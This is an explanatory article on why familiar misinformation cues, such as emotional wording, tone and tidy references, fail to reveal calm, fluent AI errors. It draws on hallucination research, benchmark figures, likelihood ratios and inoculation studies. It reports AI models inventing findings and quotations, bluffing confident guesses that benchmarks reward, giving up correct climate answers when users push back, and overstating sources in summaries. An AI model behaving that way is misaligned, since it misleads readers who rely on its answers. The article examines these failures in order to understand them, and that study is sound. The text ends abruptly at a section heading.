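# Why the usual signs of misinformation miss calm, fluent AI errors

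## What readers look for in false information, and what an AI error looks like

People who doubt a piece of information usually look first at the piece itself. They distrust angry wording, an unknown website, a badly edited picture or a clumsy sentence, and they are reassured by a calm tone and a tidy list of references. People developed these habits by judging the work of human authors. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write wrong answers in the same even prose as right ones, so their errors mostly lack the usual signs.

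An AI error can have few visible signs, as a case from April 2026 shows. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise a paper he had published with Kirsten Jack in 2018. According to the summary, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. Illingworth and Jack had in fact run poetry workshops with a Manchester group for people with mental health needs and a Bristol group for refugees and people seeking asylum, then analysed the participants' poems to learn what they knew and thought about environmental change. They never looked at memory, and the 27% figure appears nowhere in the paper. The summary also gave the wrong publication year, 2019.

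Nothing in the wording revealed the error. Illingworth says the summary was well written and had the confident tone of an abstract, and that the invented number made it look more solid because it was "the kind of detail that makes a sentence feel checked". He caught the error "only because the paper is mine". Anyone else would have had to open the paper. Knowing a lot about AI doesn't remove the need to check, either. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (May 2026) mentions that the New York Times found several made-up or misattributed quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a book on how AI reshapes reality, and that a reporter who covered AI lost his job after publishing quotations that an AI system had invented.

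A *cue* is a visible feature of a message that a reader takes as evidence that it is true or false. A *heuristic* is the quick rule the reader uses to turn that cue into a judgement. *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words* (Wineburg and Ziv, 2025) describes a pilot study in which students judged a ChatGPT answer that cited no sources. One student wrote, "It gave a detailed response." Here the cue is the detail, and the heuristic is the unspoken rule that anyone who can supply so much detail probably knows the subject.

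*Misinformation* is false or misleading information, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. A *machine error*, which most people call a hallucination, is a false statement that an AI system makes when nobody has told it to deceive. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy*, describes an example from February 2025, when Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary that appears with search results, presented as fact an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers. Google didn't mean to mislead anyone, but the claim is still misinformation under the broad definition, which Shao shares, and it is natural to look for such errors with the tools that people use on rumours and propaganda.

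Those tools have a reasonable basis. A reader who cannot easily check a claim has to judge whether its author is competent and sincere. Neither quality is visible, but among human authors both tend to leave traces. Writing like a physicist takes long exposure to physics, and most people learn some physics along the way. In *On trusting chatbots*, the philosopher P.D. Magnus (2025) borrows a distinction from Harry Collins and Robert Evans between interactional expertise, which is fluency in the language of a field, and contributory expertise, which is closer to real command of its content. Magnus observes that in ordinary people the two are "at least somewhat correlated", though some people talk fluently about subjects they don't understand. Care and tone plausibly work in the same way. An author who fixed the spelling may also have checked the figures, and one who writes to enrage may not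 care much whether the story is true. These rules will sometimes fail, but they can still be worth using when checking the claim would take hours.

Magnus lists five methods that people use to decide whether to believe a claim from a source with which they have no real relationship, such as a random web page or a Wikipedia article:

- Authority: the reader accepts a claim because an established source makes it, and discounts one from a shady source.
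- Plausible style: the reader believes an author who writes the way experts in the field write.
- Plausible content: the reader asks whether the claim itself fits with what he or she already knows of the world.
- The track-record test: the reader asks the source about familiar matters and, if it does well, trusts it on unfamiliar ones.
- Comparing several sources: the reader believes only what more than one of them reports.

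Magnus calls the track-record test "calibration", which in most of the AI literature means only the match between confidence and accuracy. He doubts that any of the five tests works well for chatbots.

### Why a model's true and false statements sound alike

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, traces confident errors through the two main stages of building a chatbot.

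In the first stage, pretraining, developers fit a model to a very large collection of text. The model assigns a probability to every possible passage, and training adjusts the model until passages like those in the collection get high probability. Formally, training minimises the average of −log *p*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is the model's probability for a passage *x* from the collection. The formula has no term for truth, so a true sentence gets high probability only to the extent that people write sentences like it.

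One might still expect a collection without errors to produce a model without errors. Kalai and colleagues show that it generally does not, and they do so by way of a yes-or-no question: is this a valid output? Take a set of statements, half of them valid and half of them random errors. Use the model as a judge, counting a statement as valid whenever the model's probability for it exceeds a threshold (one divided by the number of possible errors). If many wrong statements land above the threshold, then the model gives them real probability, and it will sometimes write them. If valid statements land below it, the probability they should have had has mostly gone to errors. Put together, this gives roughly

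error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging validity.

The full version subtracts two correction terms. The first is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, and the second is small when the model's probabilities match the text it learned from, which is the goal of pretraining.

A model will make errors wherever validity is hard to judge, and some kinds of validity are much harder to judge than others. Models seldom make spelling mistakes, because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so nothing in a person's name helps a model choose the right date over the 364 wrong ones. Models rarely miss Einstein's birthday, which appears many times in the training text, but they are more likely to get a date wrong if it appears only once, perhaps in an obituary. Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate for facts like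 these. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of things seen only once so far.

Pretraining teaches a language model patterns, such as spelling, very well, but it teaches isolated facts, such as birthdays, much less well. This difference matters to readers because most of what gives a text its tone (grammar, vocabulary, the cadence of an abstract) is pattern. A sentence with a wrong date is therefore as well written as one with the right date. A person bluffing about an unfamiliar field, by contrast, usually struggles with the language too.

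The second stage, post-training, turns the text generator into an assistant. Developers collect people's ratings of answers and tune the model towards the kind that people prefer. According to Kalai and colleagues, this tuning reduces some falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Readers have the best chance of recognising those falsehoods, and the ones that remain are likely to be duller. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. Many of the answers were accurate, and no model repeated the core misinformation around the sensitive topics. But the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, or gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied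 in all four nations.

Tuning also affects how a model's answers sound. The Berkeley computer scientist Dan Klein told Axios that developers optimise for things like speed, helpfulness and user satisfaction, and he calls the resulting systems "plausibility engines" rather than truth engines.

Most of the public benchmarks that developers use to compare models also encourage guessing, because they award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average, so guessing beats admitting ignorance however small *p* is. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gives partial credit. "Sometime in autumn" scores nothing where "September 30" might score a point, so models bluff with specific answers. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3,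 an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January in three attempts, although his birthday is in autumn.

*Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's plain-language account of the work, blames the incentives that tests set but says the tests don't directly create the errors. OpenAI is not neutral on who is to blame, but *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) makes the same complaint about scoring and introduces a test that penalises wrong guesses. Kalai and colleagues want the mainstream benchmarks to do the same and to state the penalty in the instructions. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 90%.

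### Accidental errors and falsehoods to order

A language model can also write falsehoods on request. Sood (2026), in *AI chatbots will happily create fake news articles*, reports on an investigation in which the biggest chatbots still produced convincing fake news, with ChatGPT the easiest to manipulate. The same kind of model may be behind both the fake article and Illingworth's 27%, but the two differ in most other ways. Whoever requests a fake article chooses the false claim and can choose its tone, whether outrage or a newspaper's house style. Readers then see the article as a post or a news item, often with no hint of its source. A machine error appears in the answer to a reader's own question, often among true statements, and nobody chose it. Shao arranges such cases by how much human agency goes into the falsehood, from deliberate deception to hallucination.

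Evidence about deliberate misinformation should not be pooled with evidence about AI errors. If a researcher has a model write propaganda and finds that readers cannot tell it from human propaganda, that finding is about text written to persuade. It has no bearing on whether the same readers would notice a wrong dose in a helpful answer about a medicine. Similarly, a lesson in spotting manipulation might work well against falsehoods a model was told to write but be useless against its errors, because an error need not contain any manipulation.

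Some cases fall between deliberate deception and accidental error. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) covers research backed by UNESCO and University College London, in which all 15 models gave up accurate answers about the climate after users pushed back. Nobody asks for a lie, but the user's insistence leads the model to give a false answer. When the user sincerely believes the false claim, the case belongs with the accidental errors, since nobody intends to deceive and the text can't show signs of such intent.

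### How often current models err

Illingworth's summary came from what was then the top model. He says that models have since become much better in his own use, and that invented references, once common, have nearly stopped. Test results support part of this, but they depend heavily on the task and on what the testers count.

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026, tests specialist knowledge in business, law, health, software and other fields. It adds points for right answers, deducts points for wrong ones and does not deduct points for refusals. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% correct and a net score of 67, which implies that it gets about 12% of the questions wrong and answers the rest partially or not at all.

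The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to get right. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one, not how likely a given answer is to be false. The same Claude model's rate is above 50%, because some 12 of every 21 misses are wrong answers rather than refusals. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 4%. A model that can answer few questions correctly can still have a low rate if it declines often enough. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

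Results differ on easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google DeepMind paper of 24 November, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts. One prompt asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants, and under the strictest measure a model passes a family only if it answers every variant correctly on every attempt. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on that measure.

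| Task | Model | What the figure counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge (Artificial Analysis) | Claude Fable 5.2 | Wrong answers, out of all questions | about 12% |
| Specialist knowledge (Artificial Analysis) | Gemini 4 Carbon | Wrong answers, out of questions it did not get right | 4% |
| Easy questions (Kelly and colleagues) | Top five models | Wrong answers on a single try | 2–4% |
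| Easy questions (Kelly and colleagues) | GPT-6.2 Astra | Question families with at least one failure | 7.6% |
| Easy questions (Kelly and colleagues) | Weakest of the top five | Question families with at least one failure | 19.5% |

The figures for easy questions probably overstate how much trouble models have with ordinary ones. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five earlier models had failed on it, and 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception tasks, not from text. Still, a model that is right on one try and wrong on the next is a problem for readers, who usually see only one try.

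Hallucination rates also vary widely between models. In June, a personal blog post, arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), quoted rates from the earlier version of the Artificial Analysis test that ranged from 28% for GLM-5.2 to 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, with GPT-5.5 at 86%. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, so those rates are not exactly comparable with the current ones. Researchers disagree about whether machine errors will ever go away. Shao calls them structurally inevitable. Kalai and colleagues accept this only for models fresh from pretraining. They note that a system with a fixed list of answers, a calculator and "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. Such a system would be of little use, but a rate of 4% in a leading model suggests they are right on the narrower point that developers can get a model to decline far more often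 than most models did in June.

Neither test covers the mistake Illingworth now meets most, which he calls the overclaim. The source is real, but the summary goes beyond it, for instance by reporting a correlation as a cause. He cites a 2025 study that compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models generalised more broadly than the texts did. In the part of the study that used 100 medical articles, the machine summaries were nearly five times as likely as expert ones to contain broad generalisations. The newer models did worse on the whole, though the Claude models stayed close to the originals, and all the models tested are old by now. An overclaim is harder to catch than an invented finding because a reader who looks up the source will find that it exists and is about the right subject.

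### Scepticism, verification and reliance

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish three ways a reader may respond to such an answer, and criticise existing studies for often conflating them. *Scepticism* is suspecting that the answer may be wrong. *Verification* is checking it against something else, and they separate trying to verify from succeeding, since a person can check and still miss the error. *Reliance* is basing one's actions on the answer.

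Any of these can occur without the others. A patient may suspect a chatbot's advice but follow it anyway because they have no time to check it. Another may reject a good answer because they dislike chatbots, without finding anything wrong with it. Illingworth suspected and checked the 27% figure with almost no effort because it clashed with what he remembered of his own study. A student who asks for the same summary has no memory of the study to check it against.

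The student might come to doubt the 27% another way. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish scepticism prompted by the answer itself, such as by an implausible claim or a contradiction, from scepticism prompted by knowing which kinds of content tend to be wrong or harmful, such as numbers, citations and medical guidance. Someone with that knowledge could be wary of the 27% simply because it is a statistic in an AI summary. It is unknown whether people do examine such content more closely, because none of the studies in their review compared different kinds of content.

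Nearly all of the 18 studies in their review measure reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine scepticism. So when a warning label leads fewer people to accept a wrong answer, it is often unclear whether people became suspicious of that answer, checked it and found the mistake, or just became less willing to use the system.

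## How to test whether a warning sign works

Emotional wording is a useful warning sign only if it appears more often in false items than in true ones. It is easy to check only the false ones. Someone who has read a lot of angry hoaxes may conclude that an angry tone is a sign of a hoax, but the tone doesn't help to tell hoaxes from true stories if it is just as common in both.

Doctors have the same problem with medical tests, and a measure they use for it works equally well for cues in a text. Parikh, Parikh and colleagues (2009), in *Likelihood ratios*, define the *likelihood ratio* as the probability of a test result in a patient who has the disease, divided by the probability of the same result in a person who doesn't. For a cue, this becomes

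likelihood ratio = share of false items with the cue ÷ share of true items with the cue.

A ratio above 1 is a reason for more suspicion, and a ratio below 1 is a reason for less. At exactly 1, the cue is equally common in both groups, so the reader can ignore it.

The ratio alone doesn't give the chance that an item is false, because that also depends on how common false items are to begin with. Bayes' rule combines the two:

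odds of falsehood after seeing the cue = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The odds are the chance that something is false divided by the chance that it is true, so a 30% chance is odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a chance. The starting odds can matter a lot. In one example from Parikh and colleagues, a scan for the eye disease glaucoma has a high likelihood ratio of 20, but only about 2.5% of the group has the disease, so a positive scan alone raises the chance to only a little over a third.

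### One rule applied to posts and to AI answers

Suppose that 30% of the posts a reader sees are false, and that emotional wording appears in 60% of the false posts and 20% of the true ones. (All these numbers are invented.) The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 20 = 3, so emotional wording triples the odds that a post is false, from 0.43 to 1.29, which is a chance of about 56%. Calm wording appears in 40% of false posts and 80% of true ones, a ratio of one half, so it lowers the chance to about 18%, and the reader is right to be a little less suspicious of a calm post. These percentages match a count of 1,000 posts, in which 180 of the 320 emotional posts and 120 of the 680 calm ones are false.

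Now suppose the same person asks a chatbot questions, and 10% of its answers are wrong. Emotional wording appears in 2% of the wrong answers and 2% of the right ones. The ratio is 1 whether the cue is present or absent, so a calm answer has the same 10% chance of being wrong as any other.

But the reader has learned that calm wording halves the odds of an error. Odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 18, so the reader concludes that a calm answer has about a 5% chance of being wrong. Of 1,000 answers, 980 are calm. The reader expects about 52 of those to be wrong, but 98 are. The old cue now leads the reader to underestimate the risk, and someone who ignored tone would estimate it more accurately.

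| | Posts | AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Share that is false | 30% | 10% |
| Emotional wording among false items | 60% | 2% |
| Emotional wording among true items | 20% | 2% |
| Chance of falsehood if the wording is emotional | 56% | 10% |
| Chance of falsehood if the wording is calm | 18% | 10% |
| Chance the old rule gives if the wording is calm | 18% | 5% |

The old rule fails because the likelihood ratio has changed. If only the share of false items had fallen, calm answers would be wrong about 5% of the time, and the rule would still work. Parikh and colleagues similarly warn that a medical test's likelihood ratio stays the same when a disease becomes rarer but can change with the disease's severity, because early cases are harder to detect than advanced ones. A ratio measured on hoaxes may not hold for AI errors, so it has to be measured again on them.

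False reassurance also builds up. Likelihood ratios multiply when the cues are independent, so a reader who halves the odds of error for each of three cues (calm tone, clean spelling and a tidy list of references) will lower their estimate of the chance of error from 10% to about 1.4%. If none of the three is related to accuracy, the chance is still 10%. This calculation would overstate the reassurance even with human authors, because a careful writer tends to produce all three cues and the reader would be counting much the same evidence three times.

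Finding a cue can also be strong evidence of an error even when its absence is almost no evidence that an answer is right. Suppose that 2% of wrong AI answers contradict themselves, but only 0.1% of right ones do. Contradictions are then 20 times as common in wrong answers as in right ones, and finding one raises the chance of error from 10% to about 69%. An answer without a contradiction still has a 9.8% chance of being wrong, because 98% of wrong answers don't contain one either.

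Warning signs may fail because every available cue is weak, as research on lie detection suggests. In *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), Hartwig and Bond combined the results of many earlier studies and found that people, though poor at detecting lies, "rarely rely on the wrong cues". The behaviours that made people suspect a lie overlapped substantially with those that accompanied real lies, but liars and truth-tellers behaved only slightly differently. Hartwig and Bond concluded that increasing those differences would improve lie detection more readily than telling people which cues are valid. Eye contact was only weakly related to people's judgements, although people report relying on it. A survey that asks readers which cues they use may therefore not identify the ones that affect them.

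### More suspicion or better discernment

A person's judgements can go through the same test as a cue. Psychologists often use *signal detection theory* for this, which began as a way to study how well people pick out a signal from noise. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, apply it to people who sort real news from fake. If the task is to find false items, there are four possible results:

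- Hit: the person judges a false item to be false.
- Miss: the person judges a false item to be true.
- False alarm: the person judges a true item to be false.
- Correct rejection: the person judges a true item to be true.

The hit rate *H* is the share of false items that the person judges false, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of true items that the person judges false. In the invented example, someone who disbelieves every emotional post and believes all the others has a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 20%.

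The theory assumes that each item gives the reader some impression of falseness. False items give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap, so the reader has to draw a line somewhere and disbelieve everything beyond it. Two numbers describe the result:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] ÷ 2

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so that *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(60%) is about 0.253 and *z*(20%) is about −0.842. *Sensitivity*, *d′*, is the distance between the average impressions that false and true items make, and it measures discernment. A person who can only guess has a *d′* of 0. The *criterion*, *c*, is the position of the line, and it measures response bias. At 0 the person leans neither way. Below 0 the person tends to disbelieve things, and above 0 to believe them. (Batailler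 and colleagues count a real story judged real as a hit, which leaves *d′* the same but reverses the sign of *c*.)

The person with 60% hits and 20% false alarms has a *d′* of about 1.10 and a *c* of about 0.29. Suppose this person takes a course on misinformation and afterwards has 70% hits and 30% false alarms. They now catch more falsehoods, but their *d′* is about 1.05 and their *c* is 0. The course has made them more suspicious but no better at telling true from false. On a test with 100 false items and 100 true ones, they would get 140 right both before and after the course.

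The change looks worse for AI answers, because most of them are right. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the person now catches 70 errors instead of 60, but also rejects 270 good answers instead of 180. They have given up 90 good answers to catch ten more bad ones. That might be worthwhile if the errors are dangerous and the good answers are easy to replace, but it isn't the same as learning to recognise errors.

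Researchers who showed people only false items would see the rise from 60% to 70% and count the course as a success. They could not distinguish a person who spots falsehoods from one who disbelieves everything. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) make this their main criticism of such studies in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*. Disbelieving the truth is also harmful, since a person who rejects accurate information about a vaccine may come to believe, wrongly, that it doesn't work. True news is also far more common than false news, so a general loss of trust mostly affects true stories.

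In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (2024), Hoes, Aitken and colleagues tested three well-known measures against misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. The measures were fact-checking, media literacy tips and media coverage of misinformation. They reduced false beliefs but also made people more sceptical of accurate information.

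Separating the two measures can also change how we interpret older results. Pennycook and Rand concluded in 2019 that people fall for fake news more from lazy thinking than from political bias, because people who scored higher on a test of analytical thinking were better at telling real headlines from fake ones. Batailler and colleagues reanalysed the data and confirmed that analytical thinkers had a higher *d′*. But in one of the two studies, and in both combined, analytical thinkers were also more likely to call any headline fake. Political bias appeared in the criterion, with people more willing to accept headlines that suited their side, whether true or false, and analytical thinking did not reduce this. Discernment can also change while response bias stays the same. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues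 (2022) found that accuracy fell from 72.7% to 69.6% when participants had to hurry, with no general shift towards belief or disbelief.

Researchers disagree about how to measure discernment when people rate items on a scale. Guay and colleagues describe the usual method, which subtracts the average rating of false items from the average rating of true ones. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, object that the result depends on how people use the scale. They model two groups that are equally good at telling true from false, one that uses all seven points of the scale and one that mostly gives 1s and 7s. The difference in average ratings is 0.997 for the first group and 2.180 for the second. A course that only encouraged people to give more extreme ratings could appear to double their discernment.

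Higham and colleagues prefer a measure that ignores the numerical values of the ratings. They treat each point on the scale as the cutoff between belief and disbelief, plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for each cutoff, and measure the area under the curve. An area of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discernment. In their model, the area hardly changed when people used the scale differently. Their objection is convincing for ratings, but it is a reason to improve the analysis of true and false items. Guay and colleagues are still right that a study needs both kinds of item.

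### Questions to ask of a study

A study of a warning sign should include true items as well as false ones, and a handful may not be enough. An early test of Bad News, a game that teaches players the tricks of online manipulation, used 18 false tweets and only three true ones, and the analysis concentrated on the false ones. In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023), four student teams repeated the test with eight true tweets and 24 false ones. Belief in the false tweets fell again, but belief in the true ones fell by almost as much. Researchers still dispute whether this kind of training helps people tell true from false. A study of AI errors can include the same check by showing people correct answers from the same system and seeing whether they reject those too.

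*Was the error natural or planted?* A natural error is one that a model made, while a planted error is one that researchers wrote themselves or inserted into a correct answer. With planted errors, researchers know exactly what is wrong and can show every participant the same mistake. But they may choose a more obvious error than a model would make, or change the answer's style when they edit it. Newer models may no longer make the natural errors that researchers collected from an older one.

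The share of errors in the test also matters. Three quarters of the tweets in the study by Graham and colleagues were false, which may be why participants leaned towards disbelief even before they played the game. People who see errors in half the answers during an experiment may likewise become warier than they would be at home, where most answers are right.

The meaning of a study's result depends on whether participants could look things up. If they couldn't, the study measures how well people judge an answer from the text and what they already know, so a poor result doesn't mean that the same people would be fooled when they have a search engine and a reason to use it. If they could search, a good result may come entirely from what they found, not from the cues in the answer. Researchers can separate the two effects only if they record who searched and what they found.

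*Did the study measure belief or behaviour?* People may be good at telling true from false when asked, yet not use that ability when they act. In *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, Gawronski, Nahon and Ng describe a study of American Democrats and Republicans who were good at judging whether political information was true. When asked whether they would share it, they were as likely to choose false items as true ones, even though they were more reluctant to share items than to believe them. Sharing a post is different from following a chatbot's advice, but people may also doubt a chatbot's answer and still rely on it.

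## Looking for emotional manipulation

Advice on spotting misinformation often tells readers to look twice at a post that makes them angry or afraid. Such a post may be emotionally manipulative, meaning that its wording stirs up strong feelings and so draws attention away from the evidence. This advice has a sound basis on social media. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that found more negative emotion in misinformation than in other content. Heated wording in a post is therefore evidence of misinformation, with a likelihood ratio above 1.

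*Inoculation* trains people to apply this advice by showing them a weakened example of a manipulation technique, along with a warning, so that they will recognise the technique later. The name comes from vaccination. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five inoculation videos, each about a minute and a half long, for *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022). The videos cover emotionally manipulative language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies, scapegoating and personal attacks. Each one warns viewers that someone may try to mislead them, explains what is wrong with the technique and then gives harmless, funny examples of it.

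Participants watched one of these videos or a neutral one, then rated ten invented social media posts. Each post had a manipulative version and a neutral version, and participants saw one at random. People who had watched the video on emotional language were better than the control group at telling the two apart. The difference was 0.49 standard deviations when they judged whether a post was manipulative, 0.25 when they judged whether it was trustworthy and 0.21 when they said whether they would share it. The effects were somewhat larger in a repeat a year later with 1,068 people.

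The effect was much smaller on YouTube, where Roozenbeek and colleagues ran the video as an advertisement and within a day asked some viewers which technique a headline contained. The gain was about half the smallest effect the researchers had decided beforehand would be of interest, and was probably two or three percentage points. A 19-second video by van der Linden and colleagues did better on Instagram. About 60% of the viewers who answered a quiz recognised the manipulation in a headline, compared with 38% of a control group, and the gap was as wide five months later. But only about 1% of users answered, and the quiz had one headline and two possible answers, so the control group did worse than chance.

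All these tests measure how well people recognise a technique. The manipulative posts that Roozenbeek and colleagues wrote were not necessarily false, so a person could learn to spot heated wording every time and still not know which claims are true.

### The same claim in heated and calm wording

Many researchers have assumed that emotional wording makes falsehoods more convincing. The evidence came mostly from comparing upsetting stories with dull ones, which differ in their claims as well as their wording. For example, a report of poison in baby food is alarming however it is worded.

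Phillips, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional language reduces belief in false claims*, took false claims that fact-checkers had already examined and wrote a heated and a calm version of each, keeping the core claim the same. In Study 1a, 1,005 people each rated three claims, either all heated or all calm. In Study 1b, 1,002 people each rated two heated and two calm claims. In both studies, some participants saw a fact-check before rating the claims.

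To the researchers' surprise, people who saw no fact-check believed the heated version less than the calm one, by 0.33 points on a five-point scale in Study 1a and 0.36 points in Study 1b. Phillips and colleagues also give average reductions of 4.1% and 9.8%, which appear to include the people who saw a fact-check. Fact-checks lowered belief in both versions, but the effect was 41% smaller for the heated claims in the first study and 33% smaller in the second. Phillips and colleagues think this is because readers already doubted the heated claims, although ratings near the bottom of a scale also have little room to fall.

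These two studies used only false claims, but Study 1c also included true ones. It reanalysed ratings from 509 people who had each judged 16 true and 16 false headlines on a six-point scale, with half of each kind in emotional wording. Emotional wording lowered belief in the false headlines by 0.35 points and in the true ones by 0.14. This widened the gap between true and false by 0.21 points, so emotional wording improved discernment, at least as measured by average ratings.

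Emotional wording also made readers believe true headlines less. If all the headlines a reader sees are emotionally worded, and more than two and a half are true for every false one, the wording reduces total belief in the true headlines more than in the false ones. Phillips and colleagues accept that emotional wording may do more harm than good in ordinary life, where most of what people read is probably true.

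The effect also varied widely from claim to claim, and it is unclear what readers were reacting to. Study 1b included some pairs in which the heated version had moved test readers more than the calm one and others in which it hadn't. Heated wording lowered belief in both kinds, which suggests that the style itself puts people off. But the paper contradicts itself about the first kind of pair, reporting a smaller effect for it than for the second in the results section and a larger one in the discussion.

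Phillips and colleagues found a similar pattern outside the laboratory, in 58,358 Community Notes, the corrections that users of the social network X attach to other people's posts. Raising the share of negative language in a note from about 7% to 60% lowered its predicted chance of a "helpful" rating from 63% to 49%. Yet emotional posts received more likes and reposts than calm ones. People may share heated content without considering whether they believe it, whereas the researchers told participants in the experiments to consider this.

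If heated wording makes readers doubt a claim, and that doubt is justified more often than not, then calm wording removes a useful warning. In these experiments, people believed a false claim more when its wording was calm, and AI errors are usually worded calmly. Illingworth's invented 27%, for example, came in the tone of an abstract. A headline announcing that poetry had STUNNED memory doctors would probably have made more readers hesitate. Applying these results to AI answers is an inference, because Phillips and colleagues tested only headlines and notes. A chatbot's answer is longer and responds to something the reader wanted to know. If the inference holds, readers who look for emotional manipulation in a calm AI error will find none and have no sign that the check has failed. The fact-check results also suggest that looking up a claim is most useful when its wording is calm, because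 fact-checks changed people's minds most in those cases.

### The dispute over inoculation

If people already distrust heated wording when they stop to judge it, a video that tells them to distrust it may add little. Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024), in *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, tested this in five studies with 7,286 people. They based their headlines on real stories, some true and some false, and varied whether the wording was emotionally manipulative. The video helped people to recognise emotional manipulation, as before, but it did not help them to tell true headlines from false ones. Discernment improved only when the researchers combined the video with an accuracy prompt, a reminder to think about whether things are accurate. Even then, the improvement came from greater belief in true headlines. Beth Goldberg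 and Stephan Lewandowsky, who had worked on the original videos, also co-wrote this paper, so the findings did not come only from rival researchers.

Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) studied what people do after the training. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, 3,832 people scrolled through a simulated feed with a video partway through. The inoculation video had no reliable effect on likes or shares when the feed contained real posts, nor did it reduce sharing when the feed mixed invented examples of several manipulation techniques. Participants shared fewer manipulative posts only when every post in the feed had been invented to test emotional manipulation, and ordinary feeds aren't matched to the training in this way.

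*Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic* (McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues, 2023) reports a more favourable result from 2,430 people in Britain. The study also used a simulated platform, with real misinformation posts, and inoculation reduced engagement with those posts more than "false" tags did. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues, 2025) reports a field test on Twitter, which aimed video advertisements at lists of 967,640 users and found no meaningful change in what they posted. Only about 7.5% of those users are likely to have seen a video, however, so the test could have missed a real effect.

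The longest argument is about whether inoculation improves discernment or only makes people more suspicious. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) used signal detection measures to reanalyse five earlier studies of two games, Bad News and Go Viral!. When the true and false items were comparable, players became more likely to call any item false but no better at telling which items were false. *Re-examining the bad news game*, a later test with Indian headlines, also found no evidence of better discrimination.

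The inoculation researchers answered with a much larger analysis, *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026), which pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It found that both games and videos helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news without making them more suspicious in general. An earlier meta-analysis of 42 studies, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, had found that inoculation lowered the credibility of misinformation and raised that of real information, though it did not use signal detection measures. However, the preprint *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, which pools 30 experiments with 30,530 participants, concludes that inoculation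 and media literacy training made people stricter without making them more discerning. Paying people for correct answers did improve their discernment.

The two analyses are about the same size but disagree completely. The psychologist Tom Stafford points to a possible reason in *Helping people spot misinformation*: Simchon and colleagues used only their own research group's experiments. If those experiments share a flaw, pooling them doesn't remove it. Stafford's example of such a flaw is misinformation with clear but unrealistic signs of being false. Participants could learn those signs and score well without getting any better at judging real news. He still regards the new analysis as a reason to think better of inoculation.

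Stafford's suspicion fits the other evidence. The video worked well on posts the researchers had deliberately made manipulative, where recognising the technique meant getting the right answer. It did not help in the study by Pennycook and colleagues, where a heated headline could be true and a calm one false. AI answers are closer to the second case and even harder to judge, so the training may not carry over to them even if Simchon and colleagues are right about news. Warning people about AI as a source is a different lesson. The training could even do some harm if viewers conclude that text without manipulation is safe, although this is conjecture, not a finding of these experiments.

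### When models write to persuade

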